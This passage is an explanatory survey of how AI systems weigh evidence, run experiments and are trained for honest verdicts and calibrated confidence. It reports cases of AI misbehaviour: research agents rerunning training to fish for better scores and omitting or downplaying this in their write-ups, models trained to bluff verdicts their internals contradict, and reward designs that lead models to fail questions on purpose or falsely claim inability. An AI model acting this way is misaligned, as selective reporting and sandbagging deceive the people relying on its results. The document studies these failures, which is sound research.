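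Deliberately misleading pages were less successful. They made up as much as 24% of the top results when a traditional keyword method ranked the pages, but almost none when a language model did.

### Why ten copies count as one source

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 75%. Ten independent reports each multiply the odds by 3, raising them to 59,049 to 1. But if nine of the ten are copies of the first, they would read the same whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 75%.

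Many sources are only partly independent. For reports whose errors follow a normal distribution, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the same formula that Kohli used to count effective votes among judges. Ten such reports are worth ten independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, about 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5, and one if it is 1.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They also tested whether copies mislead models, using false claims about invented people so the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

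| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, ignored the label and treated copies as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the label too strictly. It rejected every labeled claim, including true ones, although a single report had been enough for it to accept most claims.

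A model can also recognise that two sources are related and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which came from the same clinical trial. In each of three cases, it picked out the paper from a separate trial ten times out of ten. But when asked in a new conversation to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the original trial as independent support five times out of five. In two later cases, telling it to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none.

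### What provenance, dates and independent sources can restore

Models handle warnings about copies unevenly, so removing the copies first may work better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real news articles and showed the judge only the earliest report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from roughly 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

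This depends on finding the copies. Comparing wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. Comparing names, numbers and other details caught 81–91% of the rewrites and mistook only one of 100 independent reports for a copy. In ordinary journalism, this second method recognised only 17% of pairs in which two outlets had worked from the same source, probably because reporters add their own details.

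A page that the Wayback Machine saved before a model gave its answer cannot have been based on that answer. If the page was saved later, the author may have used the model's answer or found the same fact separately. AI-text detectors do not show which happened, because a person can write an article by hand using a list that a chatbot supplied.

Counting each source only once can undercount the evidence. Using a simple model with yes-or-no reports, Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if the reports are copies. When the errors were unrelated, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their probability estimates worse. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a guide to combining medical studies, offers a sensible compromise. As Krishna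 and colleagues note, it tells reviewers to link all the papers from one study but keep the useful information in each.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same caution applies to AI agents that share a model, documents or tools. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that raises its confidence in a claim only when a separate chain of sources supports it. In tests, the system correctly withheld the increase when the sources shared an origin or a model family. The tests show that the rule works when the system has information about how the sources are related, which is often hard to get in practice.

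Two outlets can also agree to publish the same false story without copying each other. Metales and colleagues found no defence against this, because removing copies doesn't help when neither story is a copy. Someone would have to find out how each outlet learned of the story.

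## Experiments as evidence

Unlike retrieved documents, which contain only what somebody has already found, an experiment can test a claim that nobody has written about. If an AI system proposes that a cancer drug also prevents scarring in the liver, researchers can give the drug to liver tissue and measure the scarring, and the system's confidence in its proposal has no effect on the result.

Experiments are harder to use as verifiers than proof checkers. Lean gives the same result for a proof every time, but two runs of the same experiment can differ by chance. Some experiments take years. The outcome is also only a measurement, so someone has to interpret what it means for the hypothesis.

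### What a positive result is worth

How far a positive result supports a hypothesis depends on three numbers. The prior is the probability that the hypothesis was true before the experiment. Power is the chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true. The false-positive rate is the chance of one if it is false, which researchers often set at 5%. Then

P(true | positive) = prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate).

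Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The 100 true hypotheses give 80 positive results, and the 900 false ones give 45. So a hypothesis with a positive result is 64% likely to be true, even if every test is run correctly.

Now suppose the system analyses each hypothesis in 20 independent ways and reports a success if any of them is positive. A false hypothesis fails all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so the false-positive rate rises to 64%. Nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses count as successes, but so do about 577 false ones. A hypothesis reported as a success is therefore only 15% likely to be true, barely more than before the experiment. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the false-positive rate rises less in practice.

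Every figure in the successful analysis may be correct. The reader goes wrong by not knowing about the other 19.

### Why fast research makes selection worse

An agent that can run an experiment in minutes can make far more attempts than a person, so it has far more results to choose from. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improves. According to *Part III* of an online series on AI scientists, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days in the first round and kept 20 changes.

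If a useless change had a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, 700 useless changes would yield about 35 apparent improvements. The number of changes kept is therefore poor evidence that any of them worked. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that some of the kept changes were to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. A better score from a new seed is usually luck. The improvements carried over to models with more layers, which is stronger evidence that the other changes worked.

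Developers can also select among whole papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many to conferences and mention only those that are accepted. Acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has about an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

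*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports all four attempts by AI agents to produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors. Readers who heard only about the fourth would have a much higher opinion of the system.

### Preregistration, held-out data and replication

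Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data. Researchers can still plan 20 analyses, but readers will know how many there were. The researchers can set a false-positive rate of 0.25% for each analysis, which keeps the chance of any false positive across all 20 at about 5%. This stricter threshold also misses more real effects. For a standard statistical test, power would fall from 80% to about 41%.

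Researchers can also choose their analysis using one part of the data and test it on the rest. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI critic pushed a research agent towards this kind of test. The agent had planned to judge its method by how smoothly certain numerical summaries changed over time. After the critique, it planned to calibrate the method on earlier years and count false alarms and misses in later ones. In another run, the critic pointed out that one expected result was mathematically necessary, so no data could have contradicted it.

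Replication repeats the experiment with new data. If the hypothesis with a 15% chance of being true passes one more test, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, its probability rises to about 73%. If it fails, the probability drops below 4%. For the hypothesis from the single analysis, passing the same test would raise the probability from 64% to about 97%. These figures assume that the two experiments do not share a fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

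An evaluator can check computational research by rerunning it. *RSI-Atlas* (2026) does this for agents that try to improve on published machine-learning methods. Its evaluator ignores the agent's reported numbers and runs the submitted code under a fixed protocol. The code has no access to the private test material, and a separate program calculates the score from held-out answers. If a submission used forbidden information, changed the protocol or exceeded its budget, the evaluator marks it invalid before assessing its quality. This protects against inflated scores, but checking laboratory research this way usually costs much more because the experiment has to be repeated.

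### AI hypotheses in the laboratory

Several AI systems now propose hypotheses that scientists test on living cells. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose agents generate hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. The hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the system used more computation. But the system assigned those ratings itself, so only laboratory experiments could show whether the hypotheses were right.

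*AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* describes a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five of the system's 30 highest-ranked proposals for testing, and three killed leukaemia cells. This success rate reflects the combined work of the system and the experts, and does not show how well the experts would have done alone.

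A small comparison of that kind exists for liver fibrosis, the scarring caused by long-term liver damage. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, grew organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue, and exposed them to a protein that triggers scarring. They had engineered the scar-producing cells to glow, so an organoid's brightness showed how much scarring it had. They counted cell nuclei to check whether a drug was toxic.

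Co-Scientist suggested three drug targets, and one of the scientists picked two others from the literature. Drugs aimed at two of the AI's three targets blocked scarring without harming the cells. The drug for its third target was toxic and did not reduce scarring, and neither of the scientist's choices worked. With only five targets, this is weak evidence that the AI chose better. If all five had been equally likely to succeed, both successes would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time by chance.

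The finding about the drugs is more solid than the comparison, and one of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. But Guan and colleagues added the drugs at the same time as the protein, which tests whether the drugs prevent scarring, and many patients already have scars when treatment starts. Guan and colleagues also note that many drugs for the disease looked promising before failing in clinical trials.

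Co-Scientist's third test used an existing result. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They asked the system to explain this spread, and it independently proposed the same mechanism, in which the DNA makes use of the tails of different viruses. The unpublished experiments worked like held-out data, so the researchers could check the proposal without further laboratory work.

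Other systems take on more of the experimental process. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes one that proposed existing drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. After laboratory tests, including some on human retinal cells, the system analysed the data and suggested further experiments.

None of these results shows that a treatment works in people. Co-Scientist's leukaemia treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia. Even drugs much further along can take years to be approved. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026, as the company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. By then,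 the models that helped find the drug will be long out of date, so the result will come too late to correct them.

### The A-Lab dispute

Robots can run some experiments much faster, but the results still need sound interpretation. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, is the best-known example of what can go wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the pattern of X-rays scattered by the product. Software compared this pattern with the one expected from the target material, decided whether the synthesis had succeeded, and changed the recipe if it had not. The team reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

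Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Of the 36 products that they counted as claimed full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
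| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The material was already in a standard database | 3 |

The most common problem is that many targets had two metals in a regular order, while chemists already knew a material with the same metals mixed at random. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays so similarly that the two versions of one target have almost identical patterns. A pattern that is equally likely from either version is not evidence for the new version over the known one, however well it fits. Five of the products were probably known relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

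For other products, the data could settle the question. In one compound of magnesium, manganese and nickel, one peak in the pattern should be 59% as high as the tallest peak if the atoms are ordered, and 33% as high if they are mixed. The measured peak was far lower than expected for the ordered structure. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether known materials explain the data better, and that the A-Lab team had not done so.

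In a reply quoted by Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, said that additional data confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The team later re-analysed the patterns by hand and, in *Author Correction*, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. It explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected title refers to "inorganic materials" instead. The team therefore stood by most of its identifications but dropped the claim of novelty that had made the work so striking.

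An autonomous laboratory also needs to detect when a measurement is wrong. Clark, summarising the study *SciResearch-Eval*, reports that only a couple of the strongest models could cope when their equipment broke unexpectedly.

### Agents that experiment on AI

Machine-learning research avoids many of these difficulties, because an agent can run the whole experiment on a computer and get a score within hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could use such experiments to make a discovery. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They judged the results against SDPO, a technique recently invented by humans that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO.

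On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and at similar training times, the part of the method that legitimately counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported better scores, which they had obtained partly by repeating almost identical training runs. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will beat the average by about 1.9 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. The scores were real measurements, but they did not support the claim that the technique was better.

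Newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, but they still fell short of its published performance. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several negative experiments. SDPO had worked for its inventors, so the implementation was most likely faulty. Without the human paper, the same experiments might have looked like evidence that the idea was bad. The evaluation covers one invention, so it is only an early indication of what agents can do.

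Kirgis and colleagues studied more open-ended research, with no numerical score to improve. They took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer them. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

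The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code to reproduce every result. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. One agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and dropped its main claim when the rival performed equally well.

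The agents drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and rejected them when they found no effect. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Negative results from such low-powered experiments are weak evidence. If a hypothesis starts with a 10% chance of being true, a negative result lowers this to 2.3% when the experiment has 80% power, but only to 8.6% when it has 20% power. The second agent tried a few signals from inside a model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

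Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and say they recruited collaborators who did not all share it. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures.

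The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One warned that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. AI reviewers may already be able to recognise poor research, but both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

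## When a checked reward teaches a model to bluff

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can mislead a model in training. This can happen when the verifier is one-sided, able to confirm one verdict but not the other, and developers reward both. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a reward leads a model to bluff and tested the prediction on small language models.

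### A verdict that nobody checks

In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and decides whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program then runs both the function and a correct version on that input and compares the results. For example, one function should return the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d each time. The correct version computes a + (n − 1)d and the buggy one computes a + (n − 2)d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, they return 9 and 7, so this input is a valid counterexample.

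Because tests can reveal bugs but can't rule them out, the model can't prove that a function is correct. If only counterexamples earned a reward, it would have no reason to answer "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov therefore give a reward of b for "correct", whether or not it is true, r for a valid counterexample, and nothing for a failed one. A model that bluffs by calling a buggy function correct always earns b. If it answers honestly, it earns r only if it finds a valid counterexample, which it does with probability p.

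Hidden tests could have exposed every bug in this experiment. Bottman and Oblomkov left these tests out of the reward so that each buggy program would represent a program with a bug that tests miss.

The researchers' main task is a logic puzzle. The model receives facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and has to say whether a goal follows from them. It can back up "derivable" with a proof, and "not derivable" with a complete list of what does follow. A program can check both, but the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this verdict would play the same role as "correct" does for code. When they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed at least 90% honest. Developers can therefore avoid the problem where a model can prove either verdict, but not where it can prove only one.

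### When honesty pays

On a buggy program, a bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average. GRPO scores each answer against the average for its group. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected scores are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

Training therefore favours honesty if pr is greater than b, and bluffing if it is smaller.

Suppose b = 0.5, r = 1 and half of the answers are bluffs. If p = 0.6, an attempt earns 0.6 on average and the group average is 0.55. An attempt then scores +0.05 and a bluff −0.05, so the model becomes more honest. If p = 0.4, an attempt earns 0.4 on average and the group average is 0.45. An attempt then scores −0.05 and a bluff +0.05, so the model learns to bluff more. The rewards are the same in both cases, and the verifier judges every counterexample correctly. The model learns to bluff in the second case only because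 it is worse at finding counterexamples.

Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that does not divide the scores by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that the usual version would lower the threshold for one of their models to pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train a model with it.

### Seven tests of the rule

They tested the rule in seven conditions by training models with pr/b above and below 1, using the value of p before training. In six conditions, honesty was the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, or of underivable goals that it called underivable. In the seventh, which used school maths and concerned "I don't know" answers, honesty was the share of problems that the model answered. They counted a run as surviving if honesty was at least 60% at the end and as collapsing if it was at most 20%. In two conditions, the model first practised with a reward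 given only for valid proofs and lists, which raised p.

| Condition | p before training | Highest pr/b below the threshold where every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b from which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier puzzles, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder puzzles, after practice | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 |
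| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The evidence for code is weaker, because at a ratio of 1.25 the two models first fell to 0% and 7% honest and recovered only to 39% and 49% by the end of training. Most of the figures in the last two columns also come from one or two runs. The clearest support comes from the harder puzzles, where, with identical payoffs, the model avoided collapse in all three runs with practice and in none of the three without it.

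### A race between bluffing and improving

The simple rule treats p as fixed, but p rises during training because the verifier rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them. While p is below b/r, bluffs gradually replace honest attempts even as those attempts succeed more often. Honest attempts recover if p rises above b/r while they are still common, but if they disappear first, p stops rising because the model has none left to learn from.

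Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The lottery and the verifier gave the same average reward at the start, but under the lottery the model gained nothing by improving. On the easier puzzles at pr/b = 0.95, all four lottery runs collapsed, while all four runs with the verifier fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

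With the verifier, the success rate in those runs rose from 77% to about 86%. Attempting fewer hard puzzles explained only about 1 point of a 12-point rise during training in the share of attempts that were valid.

When the ratio is below the threshold, the race can preserve honesty only if the gap is small. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs survived, and at 0.80 every run collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the race and recorded a forecast for the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs had finished. The forecast was a 4–13% chance of survival for each of three runs, and none survived.

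### The pull of correct programs

Training also includes correct programs, for which "correct" is the right answer. Each time the model learns to say "correct" about one of these, it becomes somewhat more likely to say the same about buggy ones, because the updates change its verdicts on both. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, approximately, a training step makes the model more honest only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

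Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull of the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and fades once the model reliably calls those programs correct. The researchers estimated that, for the two code models, honesty would rise from the start only if pr/b exceeded about 2.1, which explains why it fell early on at 1.25.

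When they trained one code model at that ratio on buggy programs alone, the early fall disappeared. After ten steps the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set included correct programs. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy. The correct programs that caused the early fall had also kept the model from giving every program the same verdict.

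Rewarding the honest verdict too highly has a similar effect. At pr/b = 2, the two models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At pr/b = 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct, although they caught more of the bugs. Past a certain point, a higher reward for finding bugs makes the model report bugs that are not there. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result from Cheng and colleagues, who rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts so that it would stop agreeing with false mathematical claims. After training, it called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

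### Generous, then cut

These findings suggest that developers who want to use a lower ratio than a model can handle at first could start with a large reward for the honest verdict, with the verifier in place. They could reduce the reward once the model's current success rate times r would exceed b at the lower ratio. By then the model is more skilled and the early incentive to bluff has faded.

On the harder puzzles, the practice phase served as the generous period. After the cut to pr/b = 0.92, measured with the original p, three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. Without the generous period, honesty fell to 4–15% under the same payoffs before recovering to 20–47%. All three successful runs started from the same practised model, so they are weaker evidence of how reliably the first phase works.

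### What collapsed models still represent

A model that labels every goal derivable might have lost the ability to distinguish derivable goals from those that aren't. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They fitted it before reinforcement learning and then left it unchanged.

In ten collapsed models trained on the easier puzzles, the probe's scores for underivable goals had shifted towards "derivable", so its original cutoff misclassified 55–98% of them. But the probe still scored a random derivable goal above a random underivable one 92–99% of the time. The models therefore held the information that their answers contradicted, so "bluffing" is a fair description. The probe does not show whether a model uses this information when it answers, and the researchers did not run it on the code models.

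Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, on one artificial puzzle, one code task and school maths. They have not tested whether the threshold holds for larger models or open-ended work. The rule also requires a measured success rate, which developers can get only where a verifier can check the honest answer.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

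A similar calculation explains why models guess. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty.

Developers can change the incentive by subtracting a penalty λ for a wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

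λ < p/(1 − p).

For a model that is right 75% of the time, the threshold is 3. With a larger penalty, the model does better to abstain by saying "I don't know". Developers who want the model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right can use the same formula to set the penalty at 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Bottman and Oblomkov's seventh condition tested this on school maths problems. The model got 70.1% of its answers right before training, which puts the threshold penalty at 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the model ended up abstaining on 1% and 3% of new problems in two runs. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. Too harsh a penalty therefore taught the model to claim it couldn't solve problems that it could, which is also dishonest. At 1.25 times the threshold, the model kept answering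 because practice raised its accuracy on the training problems above the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile at that penalty.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tried a simple version of this reward, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They compared it with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to everything except a right answer. If a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from comparing them, whereas the three-valued reward favours "I don't know".

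The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up.

| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued one reduced right answers by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 42.8 points. This is a good tradeoff for medical advice, though perhaps not where wrong answers do little harm. The model also learned, to some extent, to abstain on questions it couldn't answer. During training, abstention became more common in groups with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one.

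A reward for admitting ignorance does not help if the model never finds the right answer. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, built multi-step problems, half of which had no solution, and rewarded models for recognising which ones could be solved. Ordinary GRPO worked poorly, partly because a group of equally wrong answers gives the model nothing to learn from. Adding one correct worked solution to each group made training more stable and improved results on both kinds of problem.

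### Why the best stated confidence is the true one

"I don't know" is a crude way to express doubt because it doesn't distinguish a 45% chance of being right from a 5% chance. A model can instead state a probability with each answer. Developers want these probabilities to be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They can encourage calibration with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

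The best-known example for language models is RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced. If c is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². A model with probability p of being right then earns on average

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The second term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when c = p. A model that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. The first term, p², grows with accuracy, so the reward also encourages the model to answer as well as it can.

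That second incentive is easy to lose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse which rewards provide both incentives in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If developers remove the reward for being right and keep only the penalty for misjudged confidence, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages −0.24 at best, but it can score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Even a reward that includes credit for right answers can have this flaw if the confidence penalty is too large. If developers double the penalty in RLCR, the best possible average for a model with probability p of being right becomes p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better to fail hard questions on purpose. In their experiments on practical datasets, rewards with this flaw led models to fail some questions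 deliberately, while sound rewards were resistant to this behaviour.

They also show how scoring rules relate to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a series of quizzes each require a different level of confidence t, give one point for a right answer, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Stating a confidence of 70% is like agreeing to answer every quiz with t below 70% and abstain from the rest. If the reward is a weighted sum of the quiz scores, the best confidence to state is the true one. With weights of 2(1 − t), the sum is exactly the RLCR reward.

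### Does RLVR make models overconfident?

Ordinary RLVR ignores a model's stated confidence, so expressing doubt does not raise its reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and testing it on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%. The paper's measure of overconfidence, which counts only the confidence levels where accuracy fell below stated confidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

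Results on a wider range of problems are less clear. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same model on maths and on code, and tested it each time on several benchmarks in that subject. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which is shown in the table below.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error | Code accuracy | Code calibration error |
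|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 47.2 points | 45.5% | 41.8 points |
| GRPO, reward for correctness only | 70.6% | 19.9 points | 58.1% | 18.2 points |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 15.9 points | 55.3% | 7.5 points |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 21.7 points | 57.6% | 15.3 points |

Plain GRPO more than halved the calibration error in both subjects, probably because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. A model that is 95% sure of every answer has a gap of 51 points if it is right 44% of the time and 24 points if it is right 71% of the time, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. RLVR can raise confidence and still reduce the calibration error, as long as accuracy rises faster. The same high confidence is less justified on problems that remain hard after training, such as those in AIME.

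### What calibration rewards recover

RLCR had the lowest calibration errors in the table but was two to three points less accurate than plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute this loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident, an update that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence, while an update that improves calibration has to lower it. Their method, DCPO, separates the two goals by rewarding the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration. In their tests on five maths benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced the calibration error from 43.5 to 12.8 points.

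Fan and colleagues did not see the same benefit. In their tests, DCPO kept its accuracy, but its calibration error on maths was no better than plain GRPO's. One reason may be its reward, which penalises the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and how often the group was right. Tan and colleagues point out that this penalty is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. Since right answers are more common, the model minimises its average penalty by always stating 85%.

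A model can also have a low calibration error without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The calibration error fell, but the model did not get better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of maths problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

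Wang and colleagues trace this to how the model behaves before reinforcement learning. All three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that a model produces, so a model that almost never states a low confidence has little chance to learn when to do so.

Fan and colleagues also found that stated confidence clustered on a few values, but their results for RLCR were better. They measured how often a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, which is 50% for a model that cannot tell them apart. In maths, this rate rose from 64% before training to 83% with RLCR and 78% with plain GRPO. Both studies used Qwen3-8B and the same collection of training problems, so the difference in results seems to come from details of the training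 or testing.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues teach the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They replace the confidence stated in each of the model's own answers with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one, so the average target is still 60%. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. This lowered calibration errors and helped models separate right answers from wrong ones under all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. Accuracy stayed about the same.

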